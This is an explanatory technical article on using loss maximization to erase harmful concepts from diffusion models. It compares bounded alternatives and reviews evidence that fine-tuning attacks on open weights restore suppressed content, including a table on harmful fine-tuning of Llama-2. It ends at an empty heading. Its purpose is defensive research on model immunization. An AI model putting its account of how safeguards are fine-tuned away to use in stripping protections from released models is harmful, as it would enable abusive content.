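# Loss Maximization on Harmful Data in Diffusion Models, and Why Fine-Tuning Can Undo It

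## Diffusion models, fine-tuning and what unlearning is meant to achieve

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Stable Diffusion is a widely used example, and anyone can download its weights. Zheng and Yeh (2023) report in *IMMA* that people have used such models to generate sexual content, copy artists' work without consent and duplicate images of celebrities. Developers therefore look for ways to remove particular content from a model before they publish it. This is called unlearning or, more specifically, concept erasure when the target is a named object, style or kind of content.

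Loss maximization is one of the simplest ways to attempt unlearning. A model learns by lowering its loss, a number that measures its errors on training examples. In loss maximization, the developer instead raises the loss on the examples the model should forget. This suppresses the content, but someone who has the weights can often bring it back with a short round of further training.

### The loss a diffusion model learns from

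Training starts by spoiling a picture. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, mix a clean image $x_0$ with random noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is an array the size of the image, filled with independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the timestep $t$ sets how noisy the image is. The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. It is the product of $(1-\beta_s)$ over all steps $s$ up to $t$, where $\beta_s$ is the small noise variance added at step $s$. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and increased $\beta_s$ linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With those settings, the image's weight $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is about 0.28 at step 500 and about 0.006 at step 1,000, where practically only noise is left. The formula gives the noisy image at any timestep directly, so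 training can pick timesteps at random without computing the earlier ones.

The network then receives the noised image, the timestep and the prompt, and outputs a guess at the noise. Its loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_0,c),\,t,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\epsilon_\theta$ for its noise estimate and $c$ for the encoded prompt. The double bars give the squared difference between the true and the estimated noise, added up over all entries. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over image-text pairs, over timesteps drawn uniformly and over fresh draws of noise. This is the noise-prediction loss. Ho and colleagues trained without prompts; the version with text comes from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper behind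 Stable Diffusion. At each training step the optimizer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ and moves the weights a small distance against it.

Generation runs in the other direction. The sampler starts from pure noise, obtains the network's noise estimate, subtracts a scaled part of it, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats this down to the first timestep. Everything the sampler knows about what the picture should look like comes from those estimates. A noise estimate is also an estimate of the clean image in disguise, as *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) spells out. One only has to rearrange the noising step:

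$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The error in $\hat{x}_0$ is the error in the noise estimate multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, which is about 3.4 at step 500. So a network with a low loss on pictures of tortoises, given prompts that mention them, moves the noise towards a plausible tortoise at every step, while a network with a high loss moves it somewhere else.

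The link between loss and generation also has a statistical basis. Ho and colleagues derive their loss from an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, a measure of how improbable the model makes the training images. Lowering the bound for some kind of image therefore raises the minimum probability the model can give such images. Raising the bound lowers that minimum but does not necessarily lower the probability itself. The loss that developers use also drops the weights that the exact bound puts on different timesteps. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Ho and colleagues got better likelihoods by training on the exact bound but much better pictures by training on the simplified loss. The FID, a distance between generated and real images where lower is better, was 13.51 for the exact bound and 3.17 for the simplified loss. The loss is thus a fair guide to whether a model can draw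 something but a poor measure of how well it draws it. The claim that a high loss blocks generation rests on how the sampler works, not on the bound.

### Where the prompt enters

For Stable Diffusion, Rombach and colleagues first train an autoencoder that compresses the image into a smaller array, the latent, and then run the diffusion process on the latent instead of on pixels. The equations above stay the same, except that $x_0$ now stands for the latent.

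The network that estimates the noise is a U-Net, an architecture that *U-Net* (2015) introduced for biomedical images. Its first half reduces the resolution of the input in stages, and its second half increases it again. Skip connections copy feature maps from the first half to the second, preserving detail that could be lost at the lowest resolutions. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers, which compare the image features at each position with the encoded words and mix in information from the words that match. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) puts the U-Net of Stable Diffusion at about 860 million parameters and its text encoder at 123 million.

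Several defences work on the cross-attention layers. Zheng and Yeh restrict their defensive updates to these layers, on the intuition that the target concept mixes with the image there. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) also updates only these layers when targeting a malicious concept, but updates the whole U-Net when training on safe data.

### Three ways to fine-tune

Fine-tuning continues training a model from its existing weights on a small new dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Attackers seldom need to change that many, and experiments on image models mostly use two methods that take less compute.

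*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) teaches a model one particular subject, such as somebody's own dog, from three to five photographs. Each photograph gets the caption "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token with little prior meaning, and training continues on the ordinary loss. A second term, the prior-preservation loss, trains the model on pictures of dogs that it generated before fine-tuning, so that "dog" does not come to mean this one animal. About 1,000 steps are enough, which takes about five minutes for Stable Diffusion on a single A100 graphics processor.

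Papers differ in which weights they say DreamBooth trains and in how they write its loss. Ruiz and colleagues report the best likeness when they train all layers, while Zheng and Yeh describe DreamBooth as fine-tuning a subset of the weights, such as the cross-attention layers, so attacks called DreamBooth may change different shares of the model. Ruiz and colleagues also write the loss as an error in the predicted image. Their original model, Google's Imagen, predicts the image, whereas Stable Diffusion predicts the noise, as *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (2024) points out. Given the rearrangement above, the two forms of the loss differ only in how they weight the timesteps.

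Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced LoRA (low-rank adaptation) for language models. The method freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains an addition to it, $W = W_0 + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 4, this means training 8,000 numbers instead of a million. $B$ starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins from exactly the model the developer released.

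### The setting, and two aims that are easy to confuse

In the open-weights setting, the developer changes the weights once, publishes them, and has no control over how they are used afterwards. A licence can forbid harmful use and a safety filter can censor the output. But users can disregard the licence and remove the filter, as Zheng and Yeh observe, so any protection has to be in the weights.

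*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), by Domenic Rosati and co-workers, describes an attacker who has the full model and can choose the data and the loss function, and even alter the architecture. (If a company sells fine-tuning only through its own interface, it can intervene.) The attacker can afford enough compute to fine-tune the model, but not to train a comparable one from scratch. More recent work, such as *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), also assumes an attacker who controls the fine-tuning settings within a training budget.

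A developer in this position may want suppression or persistence. Suppression means that the released model does not produce the content as it stands. Persistence means that it still does not produce the content after someone has fine-tuned it to do so. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this distinction. Let $f_\theta$ be the released model and $\phi$ a fine-tuning procedure. Suppression requires a high loss $\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x))$ on data $x$ from the restricted domain. Persistence requires a high loss after fine-tuning, $\mathcal{L}(\phi(f_\theta(x)))$, and suppression is the special case in which $\phi$ changes nothing.

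A developer learns very little about persistence by testing for suppression. A model may fail at every prompt for a Van Gogh and still be a few hundred gradient steps from generating one. Concept erasure aims at suppression, and so does plain loss maximization, because the developer computes the loss at the current weights and does not estimate how an attacker's later training would change it. Immunization means changing a model before release so that later malicious fine-tuning fails or requires more resources.

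A defence can persist to different degrees under fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues reason that no defence can leave an attacker worse off than training from scratch, because the attacker can always discard the published weights. They count it as a partial success for the attacker if fine-tuning the protected model works better than training from scratch but worse than fine-tuning the original model.

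### Four conditions for a successful defence

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* breaks the goal into four conditions, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) restate more briefly in *Representation Noising*. Both papers are about language models, but the conditions also apply to image models if we replace the text measures, such as a toxicity classifier, with image measures.

*Resistance* concerns the attack itself and is judged against a ceiling on harmfulness set by the developer. A model has strong resistance if it stays under the ceiling however long the attacker trains, and weak resistance if crossing the ceiling takes more training steps than the attacker can run. Rosati and colleagues keep only the weak form in their restatement, which says the defence should maximize the minimum number of steps that a successful attack needs. Resistance presupposes that the model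 already does badly on the harmful material, so suppression is necessary for resistance but not sufficient.

The 2024 conditions paper also recommends measuring resistance with more than a single mild attack. It recommends large datasets, many epochs, and learning rates from too low to teach the model anything to high enough to ruin it. Surviving attacks tested at a single learning rate is weak evidence of resistance. The paper also recommends testing against attackers who know which defence the developer used.

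*Stability* means that the model does harmless tasks about as well as before. Without this condition, ruining the model entirely would count as a defense. Abdalla and colleagues try to preserve stability with a retain term, for which they use the ordinary noise-prediction loss on safe images.

*Generalization* is necessary because the developer will not have the attacker's images. The defence has to work against examples not used to build it, either from the same domain or, more ambitiously, from a different one. Abdalla and colleagues test generalization within the same domain. For each artist, they generate 40 images, immunize the model with half of them and attack it with the other half.

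*Trainability* means that harmless fine-tuning still works, in roughly as many steps as on the undefended model. The conditions paper calls this optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still safe from malicious fine-tuning, but warns that without it, people with innocent projects would have a reason to break the defence. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) makes trainability part of the goal, requiring that fine-tuning be difficult on the harmful task but not on others. This seems the better choice for image models, since much of the use of open weights involves adapting them to users' own subjects and styles.

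### Measuring what comes back

Most experiments on image models judge the outcome with three automatic scores:

- The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between a prompt and a generated image in the shared embedding space of CLIP, a network that encodes both text and images. It shows whether the picture matches the words.
- LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look to a human viewer. Lower means more alike, so some papers plot 1 − LPIPS, which rises with similarity.
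- DINO similarity is the cosine similarity between two images in the features of DINO, a network trained without labels. Ruiz and colleagues prefer it for telling apart individual subjects of the same class, such as two yellow clocks.

DINO and CLIP scores can disagree. A fine-tuned model that reproduces its training pictures whatever the prompt will score high on DINO and low on CLIP, and whether the content has "returned" in that case depends on what the attacker wanted. A DINO score of 1 is also unrealistic, since real photographs of the same subject averaged only 0.774 in tests by Ruiz and colleagues. DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion scored 0.668, and Textual Inversion, which learns only a new word embedding, scored 0.569. Viewers strongly preferred DreamBooth's pictures to those of Textual Inversion, so people can see a gap of 0.1 on this scale.

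## The loss-maximization term and what it does to the model

Loss maximization takes the ordinary noise-prediction loss and puts a minus sign in front of it. Abdalla and colleagues write the term as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\max} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_m, c_m, t) - \epsilon\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

where $x_m$ is a malicious image and $c_m$ its encoded prompt. The optimizer does what it always does and makes this number smaller. Because of the minus sign, the squared error gets larger.

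The name $\mathcal{L}_{\max}$ can mislead readers into thinking the term should be maximized, and the paper does at one point refer to "maximizing $\mathcal{L}_{\max}$". Doing that would reduce the error and teach the model to draw the malicious images better. The paper's algorithm correctly subtracts the term's gradient, so only the wording is wrong.

The formula can also mislead because it shows the clean image $x_m$ as the network's input. The network has to receive the noised version $x_t$, which is how Zheng and Yeh write it. A clean image contains no noise to find, so the best prediction would always be zero, whatever the network knew about the subject, and the loss would no longer measure whether the network can draw that subject.

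### One update

A single step of loss maximization begins like ordinary training: draw an image-text pair, in this case a malicious one, add noise to the image, run the network and measure the squared error. Only the end differs, because the optimizer moves the weights along the gradient instead of against it. If $\psi$ stands for the weights that move and $\alpha$ for the learning rate, this last step is

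$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \alpha\,\nabla_\psi \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_m,t)-\epsilon\rVert_2^2 \;=\; \psi + 2\alpha\,J^\top\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_m,t)-\epsilon\big)$$

The matrix $J$ describes how each entry of the noise estimate changes with each weight. The update is therefore proportional to the current error, and it pushes the estimate further in the direction of that error without giving the network a new target.

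In the method of Abdalla and colleagues, $\psi$ contains only the cross-attention weights. In each cross-attention layer, one matrix turns image features into queries, and others turn the encoded words into the keys and values that the queries look up. The gradient passes back through the entire U-Net, but the convolutions, the text encoder and the autoencoder do not change. The paper always combines $\mathcal{L}_{\max}$ with a representation-noising term and alternates these steps with ordinary training on safe data.

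### The same term for flow-matching models

Some newer image models, Stable Diffusion 3 among them, train by flow matching instead of noise prediction. The noised image is a straight-line mixture, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. The network estimates the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$, the direction from the clean image to the noise. The loss-maximization term becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\max}^{\text{flow}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t, c_m, t) - (\epsilon - x_m)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

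This is nearly the same objective. Solving the mixture for $x_0$ gives $\epsilon - x_0 = (\epsilon - x_t)/(1-t)$. Because $x_t$ is an input to the network, an error in the velocity is an error in the implied noise estimate divided by $1-t$. Raising the flow-matching loss therefore raises the noise-prediction loss with an extra weight of $1/(1-t)^2$, which is 4 halfway through the schedule and 100 at $t = 0.9$. The algebra in the rest of this section carries over with that change of weights, but the experimental results may not, because all the experiments described here used noise-prediction models, mostly Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5 and the older models of Ho and colleagues.

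### No floor, and a gradient that grows

The behaviour of the objective is easiest to see with a single noise value. Suppose the true noise is 1 and the network estimates 0.7. The error $e$ is 0.3 and the loss $e^2$ is 0.09. To keep things simple, let the optimizer adjust the estimate directly, with a step size of 0.05. The slope of $e^2$ is $2e$, so a step uphill gives

$$e \leftarrow e + 0.05 \times 2e = 1.1\,e$$

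Every step multiplies the error by 1.1 and the loss by 1.21.

| Step | Estimate | Error | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| 13 | −0.04 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 2.07 |
| 20 | −1.02 | 2.02 | 4.07 | 4.04 |
| 25 | −2.25 | 3.25 | 10.6 | 6.50 |
| 50 | −34.2 | 35.2 | 1,240 | 70.4 |

Noise values have an average square of 1, so a network that ignored its input and always predicted zero would have an average loss of 1 per entry. The model gradually loses its ability to find the noise until step 13, when its loss passes 1. From then on, its estimate has the wrong sign, which is worse than predicting zero. Around step 20, the estimate is almost exactly the true noise with its sign flipped. The loss is very high at that point, but flipping the sign back would recover the noise almost exactly.

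The quantity $-e^2$ has no lowest value, unlike the squared error in ordinary training, which cannot go below zero. The optimizer therefore has no solution to converge to, and the developer has to choose when to stop training.

Deng and colleagues point out the same problem for each entry of the predicted noise, where the derivative of the squared error is $2(\hat\epsilon_i - \epsilon_i)$. For training to converge, the gradient should shrink over time, but here it grows. Image classifiers have a milder version of the problem. The derivative of their usual cross-entropy loss with respect to an output score is $\hat y_i - y_i$, the predicted probability minus the true one, which also grows with the error but can never exceed 1 in size. The derivative of a diffusion model's squared error has no such limit. When Deng and colleagues tried to suppress a diffusion model using the squared error,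 the loss became not-a-number in some failed runs and repeatedly jumped to zero in another.

The one-number example exaggerates how fast the loss rises with some optimizers. Zheng and Yeh used Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so the steps stay roughly the same length however steep the slope becomes. In the example, the error would then grow by about the same amount at each step, and the loss would still rise without limit, but quadratically instead of exponentially. A real network also has many layers whose effects multiply, so even constant-length steps in the weights can produce accelerating changes in the output.

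The first steps of loss maximization may do very little, because a well-trained model is near the bottom of its loss, where the average gradient is small. A developer who responds by raising the learning rate or training for longer can go from no visible effect to a ruined model within a few steps.

### From a high loss to a failed picture

At step 500, an error in the noise estimate grows about 3.4-fold in the implied clean image. The error of 0.3 from the example therefore puts that image off by about 1 per pixel, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. That is a rough guess which later denoising steps can refine. After 25 steps of loss maximization, the error of 3.25 puts the image off by about 11, which is too far for later denoising steps to refine. The damage also accumulates, because each bad estimate makes the next input unlike anything the network was trained on, and its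 estimate for that input is likely to be bad as well.

Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025), in *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, measured how thoroughly plain loss maximization, which they call NegGrad, makes a model forget individual training images, and compared it with their own method. They started from a public model trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity portraits, and unlearned six faces in separate runs of 60 steps. To test whether a face was gone, they noised the original photograph to timestep 250 out of 1,000, had the model denoise it, and compared the result with the original using SSCD, a similarity measure for detecting copied images.

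Loss maximization reduced the similarity between the restored face and the original from 0.87 to 0.02. This is a demanding test of unlearning, because a photograph noised to timestep 250 is still largely visible, yet the model failed to restore it. But the FID also rose from 30.3 to 334.3, because the model had lost the ability to generate faces in general.

A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how far loss maximization overshoots. Alberti and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits with one image of a T-shirt mixed in at a rate of 1%. Because the model was small, they could also train another from scratch without the T-shirt for comparison. The negative log-likelihood of the T-shirt, a measure of how improbable the model considers it, was 1.00 in the original model and 6.17 in the one that had never seen a T-shirt. After 100 steps of loss maximization, it was 15.79, meaning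 the model considered the T-shirt much less probable than the model that had never seen one did. Its Inception Score, which is higher for recognizable and varied pictures and cannot fall below 1, dropped from 9.6 to 1.3.

### Why other pictures suffer

The weights that help draw the malicious content also help draw everything else. To first order, a step that raises the malicious loss $L_m$ changes the loss on safe data $L_s$ by

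$$L_s(\theta + \alpha\nabla L_m) - L_s(\theta) \approx \alpha\,\nabla L_s \cdot \nabla L_m$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that raises one loss raises the other by nearly as much as any step of that length could. Some alignment is likely because, at low noise levels, finding the noise in a picture of a tortoise depends mostly on knowing what edges and textures look like, which helps with any photograph. The damage can also speed up, because the $\nabla L_m$ in the formula gets longer as the malicious loss rises.

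Restricting the update to the cross-attention layers does not obviously solve this, because the same matrices process every word of every prompt. Zheng and Yeh give some direct evidence in an ablation of their method, IMMA, which simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during the defensive training. They removed the simulation, leaving only the maximization, and trained this version against a wooden pot. They then used DreamBooth to teach the model an unrelated object, a purse. The pictures of the purse came out badly, and Zheng and Yeh conclude that direct maximization "ruins the immunized model".

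This is one figure with one pair of objects and no score, so it is weak evidence for a general claim. It concerns trainability and does not show whether someone could have brought the wooden pot back. The problem also persists to some degree in the full method. Zheng and Yeh applied IMMA to models from which they had erased one of ten objects, and a classifier's average accuracy in recognizing the other nine in generated pictures fell from 70.6% to 49.3%.

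Language models show the same pattern, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. On a benchmark where models must forget facts about invented authors, loss maximization often made models produce gibberish, and methods based on it already struggled to forget 10% of the data.

### When the data to forget resemble the data to keep

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that adding a retain term often cannot repair the damage, because the data to forget and the data to keep are statistically dependent. If the two sets have something in common, raising the loss on the first conflicts with lowering it on the second.

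Their standard of success is the model that a developer would get by retraining without the unwanted data. Suppose the forget set $\mathcal{F}$ is a random sample of the training data. The retrained model has never seen it, so a good retrained model should do about as well on it as on a test set. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that the probability that the retrained model's accuracy on $\mathcal{F}$ differs from its test accuracy by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2\exp(-2|\mathcal{F}|\varepsilon^2)$. For 1,000 examples and a gap of five percentage points, the bound is about 1.3%. A method that drives performance on the forget set far below test performance therefore moves the model away from the retrained one.

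Their analysis of logistic regression shows what happens inside the objective, and a special case of it takes only a few lines. Imagine a classifier with one weight $w$ and training examples that all teach the same lesson, so that each contributes $e^{-w}$ to the loss. With a small penalty on large weights, the average loss is

$$e^{-w} + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$$

For $\lambda = 0.1$ the minimum is at about $w = 1.75$. Removing some of the examples doesn't change the average loss, so retraining gives 1.75 again and the ideal unlearning method would leave the model unchanged. Loss maximization with a retain term subtracts the average loss on the forget set. The two copies of $e^{-w}$ then cancel, leaving only the penalty, and the minimum moves to $w = 0$. The model loses everything it learned, including what it learned from the remaining examples. This happens however few examples the developer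 wanted to remove, because the objective averages over each set separately.

Training on the safe data afterwards does not always undo such damage. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues built a small nonlinear classifier whose loss has more than one valley. The combined procedure moves the model into a worse valley, and further training on the safe data does not move it out.

They also tested the methods on image classifiers, mainly a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, and compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings either barely changed the model or broke it. When the forget set was only ten random images, some runs appeared to succeed. But a developer can only find the right learning rate and stopping time for those runs by comparing against the retrained model, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. For one structured forget set, combining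 ascent with descent on the retained data worked without breaking the model, and removing 0.2% of the data took about a quarter of the compute needed for retraining.

It is less clear how much of this applies to diffusion models, because the experiments are on classifiers and a developer who wants to immunize a model has a different goal. Such a developer does not mind if the released model is worse at drawing the malicious content than a retrained one would be. The harm to safe data does matter, and the argument about dependence seems to apply there, since nude photographs and ordinary portraits both show skin, faces and bodies. Abdalla and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reduce the quality of safe pictures when safe and malicious content share visual features.

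### Objectives with a floor

The obvious repair for an objective without a floor is to give it one. Deng and colleagues replace the maximized error with a loss that pulls the noise estimate to zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DoS}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

The developer minimizes this term, called the denial-of-service loss, in the usual way. Its derivative with respect to each entry of the estimate is $2\hat\epsilon_i$, which shrinks to zero as the estimate does. In the one-number example, each step would multiply the estimate by 0.9. After 25 steps, the estimate would be about 0.05 and the noise-prediction loss would be 0.90, approaching a limit of 1. An estimate of zero is bad enough for the purpose, because a sampler that receives it at every step never removes any noise.

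Deng and colleagues report that this loss stayed stable throughout training. They used it to keep a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos of objects and animals, from being useful for faces. The model's noise-prediction error on faces rose from 0.477 to 0.990, while its error on CIFAR-100 rose only from 0.478 to 0.500. These figures are for their complete method, which also simulates fine-tuning and trains on the original data, so the new loss accounts for only part of the change. An error of 0.990 is close to that of a network that always outputs zero.

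EraseDiff, a method that Alberti and colleagues include in their comparisons, trains the network to output random numbers between 0 and 1. Since these numbers are unrelated to the input, the best the network can do is output their mean, 0.5. Its average loss against the true noise would then settle at 1.25. Even with a retain term, EraseDiff raised the FID on celebrity portraits from 30.3 to 117.8, much less than loss maximization did but enough to spoil the pictures. Training toward an objective that has a minimum keeps the loss from growing without limit, but the model still uses many of the same weights for malicious and safe pictures.

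Negative preference optimization (NPO), the remedy that Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed for language models, keeps the direction of loss maximization and turns down its strength as it takes effect. Let $r$ be the probability that the current model gives to an unwanted text, divided by the probability that the original model gave to it. The NPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

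NPO's gradient is the loss-maximization gradient multiplied by a weight of $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start, $r$ and the weight are both 1, so the first step is identical to plain loss maximization. As the text becomes less probable, the weight falls towards zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is about 0.24 after the log-probability drops by 20, and about 0.01 after a drop of 50. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes loss maximization. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than loss maximization does. On the benchmark of invented authors, it gave reasonable results even when the model had to forget half of the data.

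Diffusion models do not provide the exact probabilities that NPO needs, but the noise-prediction loss could stand in for the negative log-probability, since the loss comes from a bound on that quantity. With $\beta = 1$, the weight in the one-number example would then be about 0.57 when the error reached 1 and about 0.04 when it reached 2. The estimate would slow down soon after passing zero, so the stopping time would not have to be chosen so carefully.

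### Holding the ascent in check

Alberti and colleagues leave the unbounded term as it is and limit its influence. If $k$ of the $n$ training images are to go, their loss, called SISS, amounts to

$$L_{\text{keep}}(\theta) - s\,\frac{k}{n-k}\,L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

where each $L$ is the ordinary noise-prediction loss on the images in question and $s$ sets the strength of the unlearning. During training they keep adjusting $s$ so that the gradient of the forgetting term has about 10% of the length of the gradient of the keeping term. An exploding gradient can then no longer take over the update.

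Alberti and colleagues prove that this protects the retained images. If the disturbance is at most a fraction $p$ as long as the true gradient, a small enough step still reduces the retained loss, by at least roughly $1-p$ times what an undisturbed step would guarantee. With $p = 0.1$, about 90% of the guaranteed progress remains. The proof holds for a disturbance in any direction, so it doesn't establish whether the model forgets. They acknowledge this and rely on experiments for evidence of forgetting.

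SISS also uses importance sampling to save computation. Evaluating the two losses separately takes two passes through the network, so SISS draws one noised image from a mixture of the two sources and reweights it to serve both terms. This seems to affect computation more than forgetting, since a version with two separate passes did slightly better on the portraits, with a similarity of 0.32 and an FID of 20.1, compared with 0.36 and 25.1 for SISS. The balance of the mixture did matter. When all the noised images came from the faces to forget, the FID rose to 327.8, about the same as for plain loss maximization.

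In *ReTrack*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026) object to the ascent term itself. They call an objective unbiased if training on it from scratch would produce the same model as training on the retained data alone. Plain fine-tuning on the retained images is unbiased, but it rarely trains on the region near the unwanted images, so it hardly changes the model there. Loss maximization, SISS and EraseDiff do change the model in that region, but each includes a term that pulls it toward a different solution from retraining. Shi and colleagues blame this bias for the loss of quality.

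Alberti and colleagues show that at $s = 0$ the SISS loss is exactly the ordinary loss on the retained images, which slightly qualifies the criticism of SISS. The importance sampling therefore introduces no bias. The bias comes from the extra weight on forgetting, which also makes the method forget quickly.

ReTrack gives the network somewhere to go. It adds noise to an unwanted image $a_u$ to get $x_t$, finds the ten retained images most similar to $a_u$, and trains the network as if $x_t$ had come from one of them. For a neighbour $a_r$, the target for the noise estimate is

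$$\frac{x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,a_r}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

and neighbours closer to $x_t$ count for more. A denoising path that used to end at the unwanted face now ends at a similar face. The loss is an ordinary squared error with a floor, and because the targets are real images near the old one, the network only needs a small correction. Using all the retained images would keep the objective unbiased, while using ten is an approximation. In the experiment with digits and T-shirts it made little difference whether Shi and colleagues used one neighbour or a thousand.

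Both papers tested these methods on CelebA-HQ. Alberti and colleagues ran 60 steps on each of six faces, and Shi and colleagues ran 40 steps on each of ten. The FID of the untouched model differs between the papers, so figures can be compared only within the same paper. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Similarity to the face, 60 steps | FID, 60 steps | Similarity to the face, 40 steps | FID, 40 steps |
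|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.87 | 30.3 | 0.88 | 18.0 |
| Fine-tuning on retained images | 0.87 | 19.6 | 0.89 | 22.2 |
| Loss maximization | 0.02 | 334.3 | 0.14 | 424.6 |
| EraseDiff | 0.19 | 117.8 | 0.33 | 113.2 |
| SISS | 0.36 | 25.1 | 0.50 | 22.0 |
| ReTrack | – | – | 0.41 | 21.3 |

The methods that forget most thoroughly also do the most damage. SISS and ReTrack sacrifice some forgetting to keep the pictures about as good as before. The difference between the two is modest, given that ReTrack's similarity scores have a standard deviation of 0.16 across faces. SISS also held up under repeated use, with an FID of 20.3 after Alberti and colleagues had removed 50 faces one after another.

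The results were similar on the digits and T-shirts, where Shi and colleagues gave each method 50 steps. Loss maximization and ReTrack both left no T-shirts in 50,000 samples, but the FID was 276.7 for loss maximization and 2.1 for ReTrack. The original model's was 1.2. SISS still produced a T-shirt in about 0.05% of samples, but Alberti and colleagues had found none after 300 steps, so it may just need more steps. ReTrack also needs its retain term, since the FID rose to 14.2 without it.

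For Stable Diffusion, both teams tried to remove training images that the model reproduces almost exactly for certain prompts. Alberti and colleagues slightly altered 45 such prompts so that the model would also produce other pictures, then applied SISS to each. They counted a run as a success if none of 16 samples was a copy at the end and image quality had stayed above a threshold throughout. SISS succeeded on almost 90% of the prompts. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, loss maximization again caused slightly more forgetting than ReTrack but seriously degraded the pictures.

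These results all measure suppression. There is reason to expect little persistence from SISS and ReTrack, because both treat a model retrained without the unwanted images as the ideal. Such a model has never seen the images but can still learn them. Fine-tuning with DreamBooth could add the missing face, just as it adds an unfamiliar dog to Stable Diffusion. A bounded or carefully balanced objective makes loss maximization less destructive, but the undamaged weights also help an attacker who fine-tunes the model.

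## How far fine-tuning restores the content

The most direct test of whether loss maximization survives fine-tuning comes from language models. Rosati and colleagues took Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, and raised its loss on harmful answers, either alone (gradient ascent) or with a retain term (the adversarial loss). They then fine-tuned each version as an attacker would, on harmful questions paired with compliant answers.

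The attacks varied in strength, which was set by the number of examples and the learning rate. The middle learning rate was twice the lowest, and the highest was a third above the middle. A classifier scored the models' answers, giving higher scores to more harmful ones.

| Attack | Undefended model | After gradient ascent | After the adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
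| Lowest rate, 1,000 examples | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Lowest rate, 10,000 examples | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Middle rate, 1,000 examples | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Middle rate, 10,000 examples | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Highest rate, 1,000 examples | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Highest rate, 10,000 examples | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Both defences helped against the weakest attack. The adversarial loss kept the score at 0.26, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model. With ten times as many examples, the score rose to 0.70, almost as high as the undefended model's. Doubling the learning rate had nearly the same effect, and at the highest rate the adversarial loss gave no protection. Raising the learning rate doesn't add training steps, so the defence achieved very little by the measure of resistance that Rosati and colleagues use, which is the number of extra steps an attacker needs.

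Gradient ascent alone also made the model worse before any attack, with a score of 0.24 instead of 0.05. It presumably damaged some of the weights behind the refusals, since the version with a retain term did not have this problem.

A model may score high after an attack because it learned from the attacker's examples rather than because its old content returned. To control for this, Rosati and colleagues included a copy of the network with random weights. After training on 10,000 examples, this copy scored between 0.82 and 0.86, higher than any other model in the comparison, because it had learned to imitate the wording of harmful answers. The runs with 10,000 examples therefore can't be used to distinguish restored content from newly learned content.

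The runs with 1,000 examples are more informative. In those runs, the random network reached only 0.46 to 0.49, while the adversarial-loss model reached 0.64 at the middle rate and 0.77 at the highest. Something left in the adversarial-loss model's weights must explain the difference, although part of what was left may be general English ability.

### A threshold that a weak test misses

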